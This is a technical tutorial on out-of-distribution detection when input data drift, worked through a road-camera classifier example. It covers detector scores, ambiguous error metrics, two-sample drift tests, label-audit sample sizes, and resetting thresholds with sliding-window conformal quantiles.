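# Out-of-distribution detection on drifting data: recalibration, temporal consistency and test-time adaptation

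## Background: detectors, thresholds and kinds of drift

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that belong to none of the classes a machine-learning classifier has learned. It is needed because a classifier assigns every input to one of its known classes, often with high confidence. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and the network gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. An OOD detector runs alongside the classifier and flags such inputs so that a person or a cautious fallback rule can handle them.

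Developers usually set up a detector once, using data from before deployment. *Drift* is a change in the input distribution over time. It can degrade a detector that worked well at first, without causing a software error that would reveal the problem.

Suppose a camera above a country road uses a classifier trained on images from June to August, with five classes: car, lorry, bus, motorcycle and bicycle. By October the light is low and the road is wet, and one night in December it snows. A car in the snow is *in-distribution* (ID) because it belongs to a known class, even though its appearance has changed, so the system should accept it and name it. A deer on the road belongs to none of the five classes, so it is OOD and the system should flag it. The snowy car and the deer are examples from *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (Bai, Canal and colleagues, 2023).

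### From score to decision

A detector computes an OOD score $S(x)$ for each input $x$ and compares it with a threshold $\lambda$. If $S(x) > \lambda$, the detector flags the input as OOD. Otherwise, the classifier's answer stands. The sign of the score varies between papers. In the three formulas below, a higher score means the input is more likely OOD, which reverses the sign used in some of the original papers.

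Two of the scores need only the classifier's output. For $K$ classes the network produces $K$ raw numbers, the logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one. Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline takes the largest probability and flips its sign:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = -\max_k \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The energy score, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, introduced as a replacement, skips the conversion to probabilities:

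$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = -T \log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)/T}$$

Here $T$ is a temperature parameter, equal to 1 in the simplest case. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but lowers the energy (at $T = 1$) by 10. Liu and colleagues compare a photograph from a known class with an image of a house number, which was OOD for their network. The softmax confidences were nearly identical, at 1.0 and 0.99, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. Over six OOD test sets, with the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images, using energy instead of softmax confidence reduced the average share of OOD images wrongly accepted from 51% to 33%. The gain varied between test sets, and on a set of texture images softmax confidence still ranked the inputs better.

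A third score looks inside the network. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, take the vector of features $\phi(x)$ from the layer before the logits, scale it to length one, and store the result for every training image. A new input's score is the distance from its own scaled vector $z$ to the $k$-th nearest stored one, $z_{(k)}$:

$$S_{\text{kNN}}(x) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert_2, \qquad z = \frac{\phi(x)}{\lVert \phi(x) \rVert_2}$$

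Sun and colleagues used $k = 50$ for a ten-class problem and $k = 200$ for a hundred-class one, and found the scaling essential to good results. The stored vectors form a *reference memory*. For the road camera, this memory contains only vectors from summer images.

To set the threshold $\lambda$, the developers score held-out ID data, meaning images of the known classes that were not used in training, and choose $\lambda$ so that 95% of the scores fall below it. With 2,000 held-out images, $\lambda$ is just above the 1,900th-lowest score. This is *threshold calibration*, which means setting the threshold so that the share of ID inputs the detector flags meets a target, here 5%. (Probability calibration, by contrast, makes stated confidences match observed frequencies.) The procedure needs no OOD examples, which is useful because the developers can't know in advance what unfamiliar objects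 will appear on the road. But the 5% rate holds only while ID inputs keep producing scores like those of the held-out set.

### Two errors and one confusing name

The *false alarm rate* is the share of ID inputs that the detector flags. The *miss rate* is the share of OOD inputs that it accepts. Suppose that on one day the camera records 1,000 images of known vehicles and 200 of other things:

| | Accepted | Flagged | Total |
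|---|---|---|---|
| ID (known vehicles) | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| OOD (anything else) | 80 | 120 | 200 |

The false alarm rate is 50/1,000, or 5%, and the miss rate is 80/200, or 40%. Calibration set the false alarm rate but did not control the miss rate, which depends on what the unknown inputs look like. Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, cite miss rates between 60% and 96% on a standard benchmark at thresholds that accept 95% of ID inputs. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, held one detector at a single threshold with 5% false alarms. It missed 4.3% of the images in one OOD test set and 50.9% in another. So a detector's miss rate can jump when a new kind of unknown input appears, even if the ID inputs haven't changed.

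Many papers don't use these names and instead report a "false positive rate" (FPR), which can mean either error, depending on the paper. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) treats OOD as the positive class, so a false positive is a vehicle that raises an alarm, and the FPR in the table is 5%. Liu, Sun, Bai and their respective colleagues treat ID as positive, so a false positive is a deer that passes as a vehicle, and the FPR in the same table is 40%.

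The common summary figure FPR95 is also ambiguous, since the same detector can have two different values on the same day depending on which class is positive. If ID is positive, the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, and FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that get through, which is 40% here. If OOD is positive, the threshold is lowered until it catches 95% of OOD inputs, 190 of the 200, and FPR95 is the false alarm rate. If 300 vehicles are also caught, that rate is 30%. *OpenOOD* (2022) treats ID as positive, while its successor, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), treats OOD as positive. A survey, *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), defines FPR95 as OOD inputs mistaken for ID but then describes it as a measure of false alarms. From here on, FPR95 means the miss rate at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs.

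AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids this problem. It is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input, so it is 100% for perfect separation and 50% for a useless detector. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that swapping the positive class and flipping the scores leaves it unchanged. It also does not depend on the threshold, which is both a strength and a weakness under drift. If snow adds the same amount to every score, the ranking of inputs and the AUROC stay the same, but the false alarm rate at the old threshold can rise towards 100% until a new threshold is set. If snow instead raises the vehicles' scores into the range of the deer's, AUROC falls, and no threshold can restore the separation.

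None of these measures accounts for how common OOD images are, which affects the share of flags that are correct. In the table, 120 of the 170 flags are correct. Had there been 10 OOD images that day instead of 200, the same detector with the same two error rates would have produced 6 correct flags and 50 false ones, a difference that anyone reviewing the flags would notice immediately.

### The stream as a changing mixture

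Bai and colleagues describe deployment data as a mixture of three populations: ID inputs like those in training, ID inputs whose appearance has shifted, and OOD inputs. Their mixture is static. Naiknaware, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Temp-SCONE*, let the shares and the two shifted populations vary with time but keep the first population fixed. On a real road that one moves too, if only because fewer people cycle in January. With everything free to move, the distribution of inputs at time $t$ is

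$$P_t = (1 - c_t - \pi_t)\,P_t^{\text{ID}} + c_t\,P_t^{\text{cov}} + \pi_t\,P_t^{\text{OOD}}$$

where $c_t$ is the share of ID inputs with shifted appearance and $\pi_t$, the *contamination rate*, is the share of OOD inputs. (Bai and colleagues call the middle population "covariate OOD", although they too want the detector to accept it.)

The formula shows how a threshold goes stale. Suppose the summer threshold flags 5% of vehicles in clear conditions and 45% of vehicles in snow. In July the false alarm rate is 5%. In a January week when half the vehicles pass in snow, it is 25%, even though the detector hasn't changed.

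The OOD distribution also drifts, because snow changes how both deer and cars look. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) addresses this setting, in which known and unknown inputs go through the same change in conditions together. The OOD fraction $\pi_t$ can also vary from hour to hour. A herd crossing the road produces a *burst*, a run of OOD inputs that arrive together, and for those few minutes most of the stream may be deer.

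### Kinds of drift

*Drift Happens* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of drift by which part of the relation between inputs $X$ and labels $Y$ changes. In OOD detection, new classes can also appear, which *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) and many other papers call semantic shift.

| Kind | What changes | On the road camera | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate drift | How inputs look, $P(X)$, while $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same | Snow, dusk, a dirty lens | Accept |
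| New classes | Inputs from outside the known classes appear | Deer, sledges | Flag |
| Class frequencies (label drift) | $P(Y)$ | Fewer bicycles, more lorries | Accept |
| Label meaning (concept drift) | $P(Y \mid X)$ | The road authority reclassifies electric bicycles as motorcycles | Accept, and teach the classifier the new rule |

Like "FPR", the names for kinds of drift have no settled meaning. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, includes new classes under "concept shift", a term that elsewhere means a change in what the labels mean.

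A change in class frequencies can move the false alarm rate because the 5% target is an average over classes. If the detector flags 2% of cars and 15% of lorries, a winter with more lorries brings more false alarms, even if the lorries look the same as they did in August. A change in label meaning leaves the images and their scores the same, so an OOD detector can't detect it, and finding it requires fresh labels.

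Real causes of drift rarely fit a single category in the table. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night, which is covariate drift, but also notes operational changes that cause covariate and semantic shifts at once. For the camera, a new ski resort up the road would cause both.

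The pace of drift matters separately from its kind. Autumn light fades *gradually*, so the last few days of images remain a fair guide to today. Snow arrives *abruptly*, and for some hours the images from before it are the wrong ones to learn from. Winter is also *recurring*, so a system that overwrites everything it learned in January has to learn it again the next year.

### When a familiar thing looks strange

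Whether a detector should accept drifted ID inputs depends on what it is for. Zhang and colleagues defend accepting them with the example of a blurry photograph of a dog, which a classifier should still recognise as a dog. A reasonable objection is that if the classifier can no longer tell a snowy lorry from a snowy bus, flagging the image prevents a mistake. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) describes this alternative as failure detection, where shifted inputs count as ID only if the classifier gets them right. The drawback on the road is that human reviewers would have to check every hard winter image. However, accepting drifted vehicles only makes sense if someone also monitors the classifier's accuracy on them.

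Existing detectors are bad at distinguishing changes in appearance from new classes. In *ImageNet-OOD*'s tests, artificially corrupting photographs from known classes affected every detector's scores, and the corrupted photographs scored as more OOD than photographs of new classes. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) likewise found that leading methods rely heavily on changes in appearance and easily mistake shifted ID data for OOD. This is unsurprising, because snow and a new class such as a deer can both weaken the logits and move the features away from the stored summer vectors.

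Mistaking shifted ID images for unknowns can also reduce the classifier's accuracy. Bai and colleagues tested an earlier method, WOODS, which trains the network to reject as much of an unlabelled stream as it can while still accepting clean ID data. When the stream contained shifted ID images, WOODS learned to reject them along with the real unknowns, and its classification accuracy on shifted images from a ten-class set was 53%. Their method, which enforces a margin between the ID data and the rejection boundary, reached 85%.

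### What can change, and on what information

When a detector is out of date, its operator can change four parts of the system. The threshold is the easiest to change because it is a single number. The second part is the score, where the operator can change the formula or the way it combines several signals. The third is the reference memory, where the operator can add new examples, such as winter vehicles. The fourth is the classifier's weights. Changing them alters the class predictions and every score computed from the classifier.

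Methods combine these in different ways. *T-QPM* (Naiknaware and Sekeh, 2026) keeps the threshold fixed from the start, but recomputes the reference averages at each time step and retunes how the score combines its parts. *AUTO* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) updates the last block of the network and a small memory of one example per class. This is a form of test-time adaptation, which changes a deployed model using only the unlabelled inputs it receives.

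The changes an operator can safely make depend on what they know about the recent inputs. T-QPM needs labelled ID images from every time step, which are available for few roads. AUTO uses no labels, so it has to identify OOD inputs from their scores, which drift has made less reliable. Without further assumptions, an operator cannot tell from unlabelled data whether scores rose because of snow or because of deer. Labels may also arrive late, as when a contractor annotates October's images in November, when the road no longer looks the same.

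Many systems get labels only for flagged inputs, because those are the ones a person reviews. These labels arrive quickly, and reviewers see every false alarm, but they don't see the OOD inputs that the detector accepted, such as a deer classified as a bicycle. Vishwakarma and colleagues therefore also send each accepted input for review with a small probability $p$. If a reviewed input from this group turns out to be OOD, it counts $1/p$ times in the estimate of the miss rate, to account for similar inputs that nobody checked.

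## Finding out what has drifted

A rise in the number of flags is often the first sign of drift, and the right response depends on the cause. If snow has pushed up the scores of ordinary cars, a higher threshold helps. If more deer are crossing, it only lets more of them through. So before changing anything, the operator has to tell four faults apart:

- ID scores have moved, but they still rank below OOD scores.
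- ID and OOD scores overlap more than they used to.
- OOD inputs have become more common, or a new kind has appeared.
- The classifier makes more mistakes on ID inputs.

### The faults in numbers

Suppose ID scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), OOD scores follow N(3,1), and the threshold is 1.645. The detector then flags 5% of ID inputs and misses 8.8% of OOD inputs. The difference between a random OOD score and a random ID score has mean 3 and variance 2, which gives the AUROC:

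$$\text{AUROC} = P(S_{\text{OOD}} > S_{\text{ID}}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{3}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = 0.983$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of N(0,1). The table shows what happens under three kinds of change if nobody touches the threshold.

| Change | ID scores | OOD scores | False alarm rate | Miss rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | N(0,1) | N(3,1) | 5% | 8.8% | 0.983 |
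| Both groups shift up | N(0.5,1) | N(3.5,1) | 12.6% | 3.2% | 0.983 |
| ID scores move towards OOD scores | N(1.5,1) | N(3,1) | 44% | 8.8% | 0.856 |
| A new kind of OOD input arrives | N(0,1) | N(1.5,1) | 5% | 56% | 0.856 |

When both groups' scores rise by 0.5, the difference between them doesn't change, so AUROC stays at 0.983. False alarms rise to 12.6% and misses fall, so an operator who tracked only misses would think the detector had improved. Raising the threshold by 0.5 restores both original error rates. A higher false alarm rate with an unchanged AUROC therefore requires only a new threshold.

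If the ID scores move towards the OOD scores, a new threshold isn't enough. Raising the threshold to 3.145 would bring false alarms back to 5%, but the detector would then miss 56% of OOD inputs. The fall in AUROC reveals this problem, and the remedy is a different score, an updated reference memory or a better classifier. Fitting a simple new detector to recent labelled data helps the operator choose between these. If that detector separates ID from OOD inputs, the network's features still hold the information needed to tell them apart, but the old score no longer captures it.

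A new kind of OOD input can produce the same fall in AUROC, to 0.856, while the false alarm rate stays at 5%. The operator should then look at the inputs the detector missed and find a score that separates them from ID inputs. Lowering the threshold to 0.145 would bring the miss rate back to 8.8%, but it would also flag 44% of ID inputs. If OOD inputs only become more frequent, say 20% of the stream instead of 2%, the error rates and AUROC stay the same. The flagged share rises from 7% to 22% and most of the extra flags are correct, so the operator needs more reviewers.

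Finding out whether the classifier makes more mistakes takes class labels for recent ID inputs, as with the reclassified electric bicycles. Even then, a fall in accuracy has two possible explanations, which Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, separate by comparing the old model with one trained on the period in question. Let $A(t,\tau)$ be the accuracy of a model trained on data from time $t$ and tested on data from time $\tau$. Their ratio is

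$$g(t,\tau) = \frac{A(t,\tau)}{A(\tau,\tau)}$$

with values above 1 cut to 1. Say the summer classifier names 80% of winter vehicles correctly. If a classifier trained on winter images reaches 95%, the ratio is 0.84 and retraining is worthwhile. If it reaches only 82%, the ratio is 0.98: winter images are simply harder, and a better camera or more human review would do more good than retraining.

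Iovine and colleagues found signs that the data became harder to classify in a set of American school portraits from 1930 to 2013, where the task is to tell male from female pupils. The two classes formed fairly separate clusters in the portraits of 1955–1964 and overlapped more and more in later decades. On satellite images, a model that they updated year by year kept at least 60% of the retrained model's accuracy for about five years on average after its last update. The 60% threshold is lenient, and they followed each model for at most six years. Another drawback is that the method needs enough labels from the new period to train a second model.

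### Drift tests

Most operators have far more unlabelled inputs than labelled ones, so they usually start with a two-sample test. It compares a reference sample with a recent one and estimates how often a difference this large would arise if both came from the same distribution. Han, Wang and colleagues, in *Anomaly Detection in the Open World*, built such a test for security software that learns normal behaviour and reports anything else as an anomaly. In the terms used here, normal behaviour is ID and an attack is OOD. Their test runs on the detector's scores:

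1. Collect reference scores from data that people have already checked as normal, and scores from recent inputs.
2. Replace each score by its position among the reference scores, as a number from 0 to 1.
3. Sort both samples into the same bins and compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D(P\|Q) = \sum_i P_i \log (P_i/Q_i)$, which is zero when the two histograms match and grows as they differ.
4. Pool all the values, shuffle them, deal them into two groups of the original sizes and compute the divergence again. Repeat many times.
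5. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a divergence at least as large as the real one. A value below 0.05 counts as drift.

The conversion in step 2 matters because raw scores often fall within a narrow range. On network traffic from two different periods, the test missed the drift with raw scores (p = 0.13) but detected it with converted scores (p = 0.00). On system logs, the p-values were 0.06 and 0.00, respectively.

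The same kind of test can run on the network's features instead. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared ways of detecting shifts in image datasets and got the best results from two-sample tests on data reduced to fewer dimensions by a pre-trained classifier. The researchers also found it useful to train a second model to tell old inputs from new ones, since the inputs it separates most easily show a person what changed. A test on features can detect changes that don't affect the OOD score, such as a new shade of road surface, whereas a test on scores ignores them, which is an advantage when checking only whether the detector still works.

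Both kinds of test assume independent inputs, but camera images are not independent. A lorry stuck in front of the lens for a minute fills the recent sample with near copies of one image, which makes the p-value much too small. Taking one image per vehicle avoids most of this problem.

With a two-sample test, someone has to decide which inputs count as old and which as new, whereas ADWIN (adaptive windowing) finds the boundary itself. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed it so that the user doesn't have to guess how fast the data change, and proved bounds on its rates of false and missed detections. The version in scikit-multiflow, a Python library for data streams (`skmultiflow.drift_detection.ADWIN`), keeps a window of a number's recent values. It cuts the window at different points and compares the averages before and after each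 cut. If they differ by more than a set limit, it reports a change there and discards everything older.

ADWIN detects changes in the average of the values it is given. If those values are OOD scores, it can miss a change that leaves the average the same, for instance when some scores rise and others fall. It can track the classifier's error rate if it is given a 1 for each mistake and a 0 for each correct answer, but that requires labels. A short burst of unusual inputs can also make it discard useful data. If a herd of deer raises the average score for a few minutes, ADWIN may cut the window there and drop the earlier, ordinary traffic, which would have been the best reference once the herd had gone.

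### Why unlabelled data can't settle the cause

In the earlier example with 2% OOD inputs in the stream, the detector flags 14% of all inputs if both groups of scores shift up by 0.5. It also flags 14% if the scores in each group stay the same but the OOD share grows to 11%. With a large enough sample, a two-sample test would detect drift in either case.

An operator could check the median, which rises by 0.5 when all the scores shift but by only about 0.13 when the extra flags come from OOD inputs. This works as long as snow affects all vehicles alike, but snow could hide the outlines of a few lorries and leave everything else looking much as before. In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Balachandran (2026) constructs two situations with identical score distributions to prove that, in the worst case, no analysis of unlabelled scores can help.

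With the numbers used here, his construction compares two winters. In the first, there are no OOD inputs, but the weather pushes the scores of 5% of vehicles above 1.645, where they have the same distribution as the summer scores above that threshold. The other 95% score as vehicles did in summer. In the second, vehicle scores are unchanged, but 5% of the stream consists of animals whose scores follow that same upper-tail distribution. The detector flags 9.75% of inputs in both winters. In the first winter, every flag is a false alarm and the threshold is too low. In the second, the false alarm rate is still 5%, the detector catches every animal, and raising the threshold would do harm.

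Unlabelled tests are still useful despite the proof, because real OOD inputs rarely match the ID tail this exactly. But identifying the cause from unlabelled scores always requires an assumption about what OOD inputs or drifted ID inputs look like, and the operator should know what that assumption is. Drift tests help the operator decide when to investigate, but someone has to label some inputs to find out what happened.

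### How many labels an audit needs

The number of labels depends on the size of the change that the operator wants to notice. Suppose the false alarm rate was $p_0 = 5\%$ and the operator wants an 80% chance of noticing a rise to $p_1 = 10\%$, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. The usual approximation for the number of labelled ID inputs is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2 \approx 185$$

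Among 185 ID inputs, the detector should flag about 9 if its false-positive rate is still 5% and about 18 if the rate has doubled. Sixteen or more flags would be good evidence that the rate has risen. Smaller changes take far more labels to detect, about 3,900 for a rise from 5% to 6%.

The labelled images have to be a random sample of the whole stream, not only of the flagged inputs. On the day described earlier, with 1,000 vehicles and 200 other objects, the operator would need to label about 222 images to get 185 vehicles. The same labels show how often the classifier names vehicles correctly. They give a much less precise estimate of the miss rate, because the sample would contain only about 37 OOD images. An estimate of 40% would have an uncertainty range of 24% to 56%. In a stream with 1% OOD inputs, a sample of the same size would contain about two OOD images.

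If reviewers already check every flag and OOD inputs are rare, the false-alarm rate is approximately the number of false alarms divided by the total number of inputs. The audit can then concentrate on accepted inputs, which contain the misses and most of the classifier's mistakes. Either way, the sample should come from a period with steady conditions. If the false-alarm rate is 5% in two clear weeks and 20% in a snowy week, the average is 10%, which is wrong for all three weeks.

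### When the ranking fails: corrupted ImageNet

Shifted scores are easier to fix than overlapping ones, so it matters how often drift damages the ranking itself. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* includes a large comparison of frozen detectors, which are not updated after deployment. It applies 15 artificial corruptions, including noise, blur, fog and snow, to both the ID and the OOD images at the strongest of five levels. The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over five OOD datasets and, for the corrupted images, over all 15 corruptions.

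| Score | Uses stored training statistics | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, corrupted | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | No | 86.94 | 72.81 | 75.29 | 61.62 |
| Energy | No | 85.52 | 76.15 | 76.79 | 64.31 |
| GradNorm | No | 57.26 | 77.44 | 43.62 | 50.74 |
| ViM | Yes | 87.60 | 30.28 | 75.61 | 62.86 |
| Nearest neighbours | Yes | 75.87 | 37.77 | 81.16 | 65.35 |
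| Mahalanobis distance | Yes | 80.57 | 26.25 | 69.98 | 59.21 |

ViM measures how much of an input's feature vector lies outside the main directions of variation in the training data, and combines this amount with the logits. The Mahalanobis score is the distance from the input's features to the nearest class average, scaled by the spread of the training features. GradNorm uses the size of a gradient computed from the network's output.

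On clean ImageNet images, ViM was slightly better than softmax confidence. On corrupted images, its AUROC fell to 30.28, well below the 50 expected from a random score, so it mostly ranked known objects as stranger than unknown ones. Changing the threshold would not correct this ranking. Flipping the sign of the score would raise the AUROC on corrupted images to about 70 but lower it on clean images from 87.60 to 12.40, so the operator would have to know at every moment which conditions apply.

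The pattern fits the fact that the stored statistics describe clean training images. Severe corruption moves ID images away from those statistics, and here they ended up further away than the OOD images did. Scores that don't use such statistics suffered less, and GradNorm improved, though from a very poor start. Stored statistics don't always fail this way under drift. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, ViM and nearest neighbours lost accuracy but stayed above 50 and did about as well as softmax confidence. That network was trained on deliberately distorted images, which may have protected it, but the architecture and data were also different.

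In the same experiments, the line joining the average ID feature vector to the average OOD one still separated the two groups well on corrupted images. Finding that line required the true labels, so it isn't a usable detector, but it shows that the network had kept much of the information and the frozen scores had stopped using it. (The paper's own method tries to follow this line without labels.)

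These corruptions are far harsher than a typical change of season. They are also sudden and uniform across a whole test set, while on the road snow builds up over hours and some vehicles are sheltered by a bridge. The results show that ranking can fail completely, but measuring how often it does so in practice requires data that drifted naturally.

### Drift in logs and network traffic

Security data are useful for studying drift because organisations record them for years. Han and colleagues studied ten years of traffic from Kyoto University's honeypots, machines set up to attract attackers. The traffic drifted slowly in most years and abruptly in 2011 and 2014. Connections using UDP, a basic internet protocol, made up about 1% of the traffic until 2010, less than 0.2% from 2011 to 2013, and more than 85% in 2014 and 2015.

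They also ran an unchanged detector on logs from a supercomputer. Over three successive test periods, it raised 2,404, 903 and 6,585 false alarms and missed 135, 34 and 39 anomalies. Their accuracy figures imply that the miss rate stayed below 4% throughout. The problem was with the ID data, as normal logs had started to look abnormal. We can't tell from these counts whether a new threshold would have been enough, because in the example above false alarms rose both when all the scores shifted and when the ID scores moved into the OOD range.

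The most informative case is a trial with a Chinese power grid company, where Han and colleagues monitored logs from more than 20 devices for 18 weeks and reported three in detail. The false alarm counts come from analysts' checks of the alerts.

| Device | False alarms, week 1 | Week 9 | p-value, week 9 | Week 18 | p-value, week 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 25 | 0.999 | 79 | 0.257 |
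| B | 45 | 1,027 | 0.000 | 1,678 | 0.000 |
| C | 68 | 3,071 | 0.000 | 3,103 | 0.000 |

The drift test found drift on devices B and C, where false alarms had risen sharply. After an update in week 9, the week-18 counts for those two devices were 154 and 98. The test found no drift on device A, even though false alarms had grown more than fivefold by week 18. The absolute number was still small, and the authors treat the device as stable. But a test on the whole distribution of scores can easily miss a change in the top few percent, which produce the false alarms.

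Devices B and C had identical p-values but had drifted for different reasons. On B, the number of users and their use of file transfers had changed gradually. On C, a system update around week 9 had changed the order in which services started after a reboot, and some operators had also started services and forgotten to close them. The researchers found these causes by using software to pick out the log entries that contributed most to the change, then having people who knew the system read them. For device A, an operator read about 200 entries in half an hour.

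## Resetting the threshold from a sliding window

If drift has moved ID and OOD scores together, the operator only needs a new threshold. The simplest way to keep it current is to recompute it regularly from recent ID scores. This requires a window in which a person has confirmed every input as ID; a window that may contain OOD inputs needs extra precautions. Keeping the old threshold can cause many more false alarms than intended. Balachandran aimed for a false alarm rate of 10%, but in the test cases where drift had pushed the rate at least a fifth above that target, the old threshold flagged 19.4% of ID inputs on average.

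### The procedure

1. Draw a random sample from the stream, have a reviewer pick out the ID inputs, and store the scores of the latest $n$.
2. Sort the scores and compute $k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the target false alarm rate and the brackets mean rounding up.
3. Use the $k$-th lowest score as the threshold $\lambda$.
4. When new confirmed ID inputs arrive, drop the oldest scores and repeat.

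With a 5% target and 199 stored scores, the threshold is the 190th-lowest score.

Statisticians call this split conformal prediction. They mostly use it to put an interval around a predicted number, such as tomorrow's electricity demand, with a width based on the model's past errors. Here the OOD score replaces the error, and a false alarm corresponds to a true value outside the interval.

The "+1" counts the new input alongside the stored ones, which matters in small windows. With 50 scores, the ordinary 95% quantile is the 48th-lowest, which gives an average false alarm rate of 3/51, or 5.9%. The corrected formula uses the 49th, which gives 2/51, or 3.9%. With fewer than 19 scores, $k$ is larger than $n$, so the threshold is infinite and the detector flags nothing.

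The window has to include ID inputs that the detector flagged by mistake. If the operator stored only accepted vehicles, each reset would cut off the top 5% of the remaining scores, and after ten complete refills of the window the detector would flag 43% of vehicles, even without drift.

### What the guarantee requires

The guarantee assumes that the stored scores and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same if someone shuffles their order. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable. If there are also no ties, the new score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ ranks, and it exceeds the threshold only if its rank is above $k$:

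$$P(S_{\text{new}} > \lambda) = \frac{n+1-k}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

The rate is also never more than $1/(n+1)$ below the target. These bounds do not depend on the shape of the score distribution or on how good the detector is.

However, the 5% is an average over all the windows the operator might have drawn. Across windows of 50 scores, the actual false alarm rate averages 3.9%, with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. With 1,000 scores, the standard deviation is 0.7 points.

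Drift breaks exchangeability. If the snow is getting heavier, the newest score tends to rank near the top, so it exceeds the threshold more than 5% of the time. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) shows that the proof fails where it calculates how likely the newest score is to equal each observed value. Under exchangeability, these probabilities are all the same.

In a simulation with gradual drift from *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022), the standard method weighted the whole history equally, and its intervals missed 16.2% of true values against a target of 10%. *OmniST* (2026), a forecasting method for places without sensors, recomputes the quantile from a recent window for this reason. It held its target most reliably when it also used past errors to correct the result, an idea from *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution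 Shift* (2021), though the intervals became wider.

### How long the window should be

A short window gives a noisy threshold and a long one gives an outdated threshold. To find the best compromise, suppose ID scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and their mean rises by $\delta$ with each confirmed ID input. The scores in the window are on average about $n/2$ inputs old, so the threshold lags by about $\delta n/2$. The standard error of the 95% quantile is approximately

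$$\text{SE} = \frac{\sqrt{0.95 \times 0.05}}{0.103\sqrt{n}} \approx \frac{2.11}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where 0.103 is the height of the normal curve at 1.645. This is about twice the standard error of the mean, because few scores fall near the threshold. Adding the squares of the lag and the standard error gives the mean squared error of the threshold:

$$E(n) = \frac{\delta^2 n^2}{4} + \frac{2.11^2}{n}$$

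Setting the derivative to zero gives $\delta^2 n/2 = 2.11^2/n^2$, and therefore

$$n^* = (2 \times 2.11^2)^{1/3}\,\delta^{-2/3} \approx 2.07\,\delta^{-2/3}$$

For $\delta = 0.001$, the best window has about 207 scores.

| Window | Lag | Standard error | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 207 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.50 |

The window of 50 is nearly up to date but noisy. The window of 1,000 is precise about conditions that have passed, and its false alarm rate settles at about 11%. (A lag of 0.50 would give 12.6%. The formula slightly overstates the lag in long windows, because the drift also spreads out the scores inside them.)

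If scores fall at the same speed, as they might in spring, the same long window leaves the threshold too high, and false alarms drop to 1.3%. If OOD scores average 3 standard deviations above ID scores and fall with them, the miss rate rises from 8.8% to about 22%. An operator is less likely to notice this error because there are fewer false alarms to prompt complaints.

Because of the exponent $-2/3$, if drift is eight times slower, the best window is four times as long. Halving the best window raises the combined error by about 20% and doubling it by about 30%, so the operator can misjudge the speed of drift nearly threefold with only that much added error.

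$\delta$ measures drift per *confirmed* input, not per day. Suppose autumn raises vehicle scores by 0.01 standard deviations a day. With 50 confirmed vehicles a day, $\delta$ is 0.0002 and the best window holds about 600 scores, or 12 days of data. With 500 a day, it holds about 2,800 scores, which cover less than 6 days. More labelling therefore lets the operator use a larger and more recent window.

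### Letting the data choose the window

The formula needs a value for $\delta$, and real drift rarely has a constant speed. Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference under Unknown Temporal Drift*, choose the window from the scores themselves. Each time the threshold is due for a reset, their method goes through these steps:

1. Compute a candidate threshold from each window length, for example the latest 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to the whole history.
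2. Test each candidate on every shorter window, by finding the share of the most recent scores that fall below it. This should be close to 95%.
3. Subtract the difference that chance alone could explain. The largest remainder, multiplied by a constant, is the estimated error from drift.
4. Add the expected sampling error for that window length, and choose the length with the smallest total.

Suppose a threshold set from the latest 1,024 scores should have 95% of scores below it, but only 80% of the latest 64 are. With 64 scores, the standard error is about 2.7 points, so the 15-point gap is clear evidence that the older scores no longer apply. The method therefore penalizes the long window heavily and selects a shorter one.

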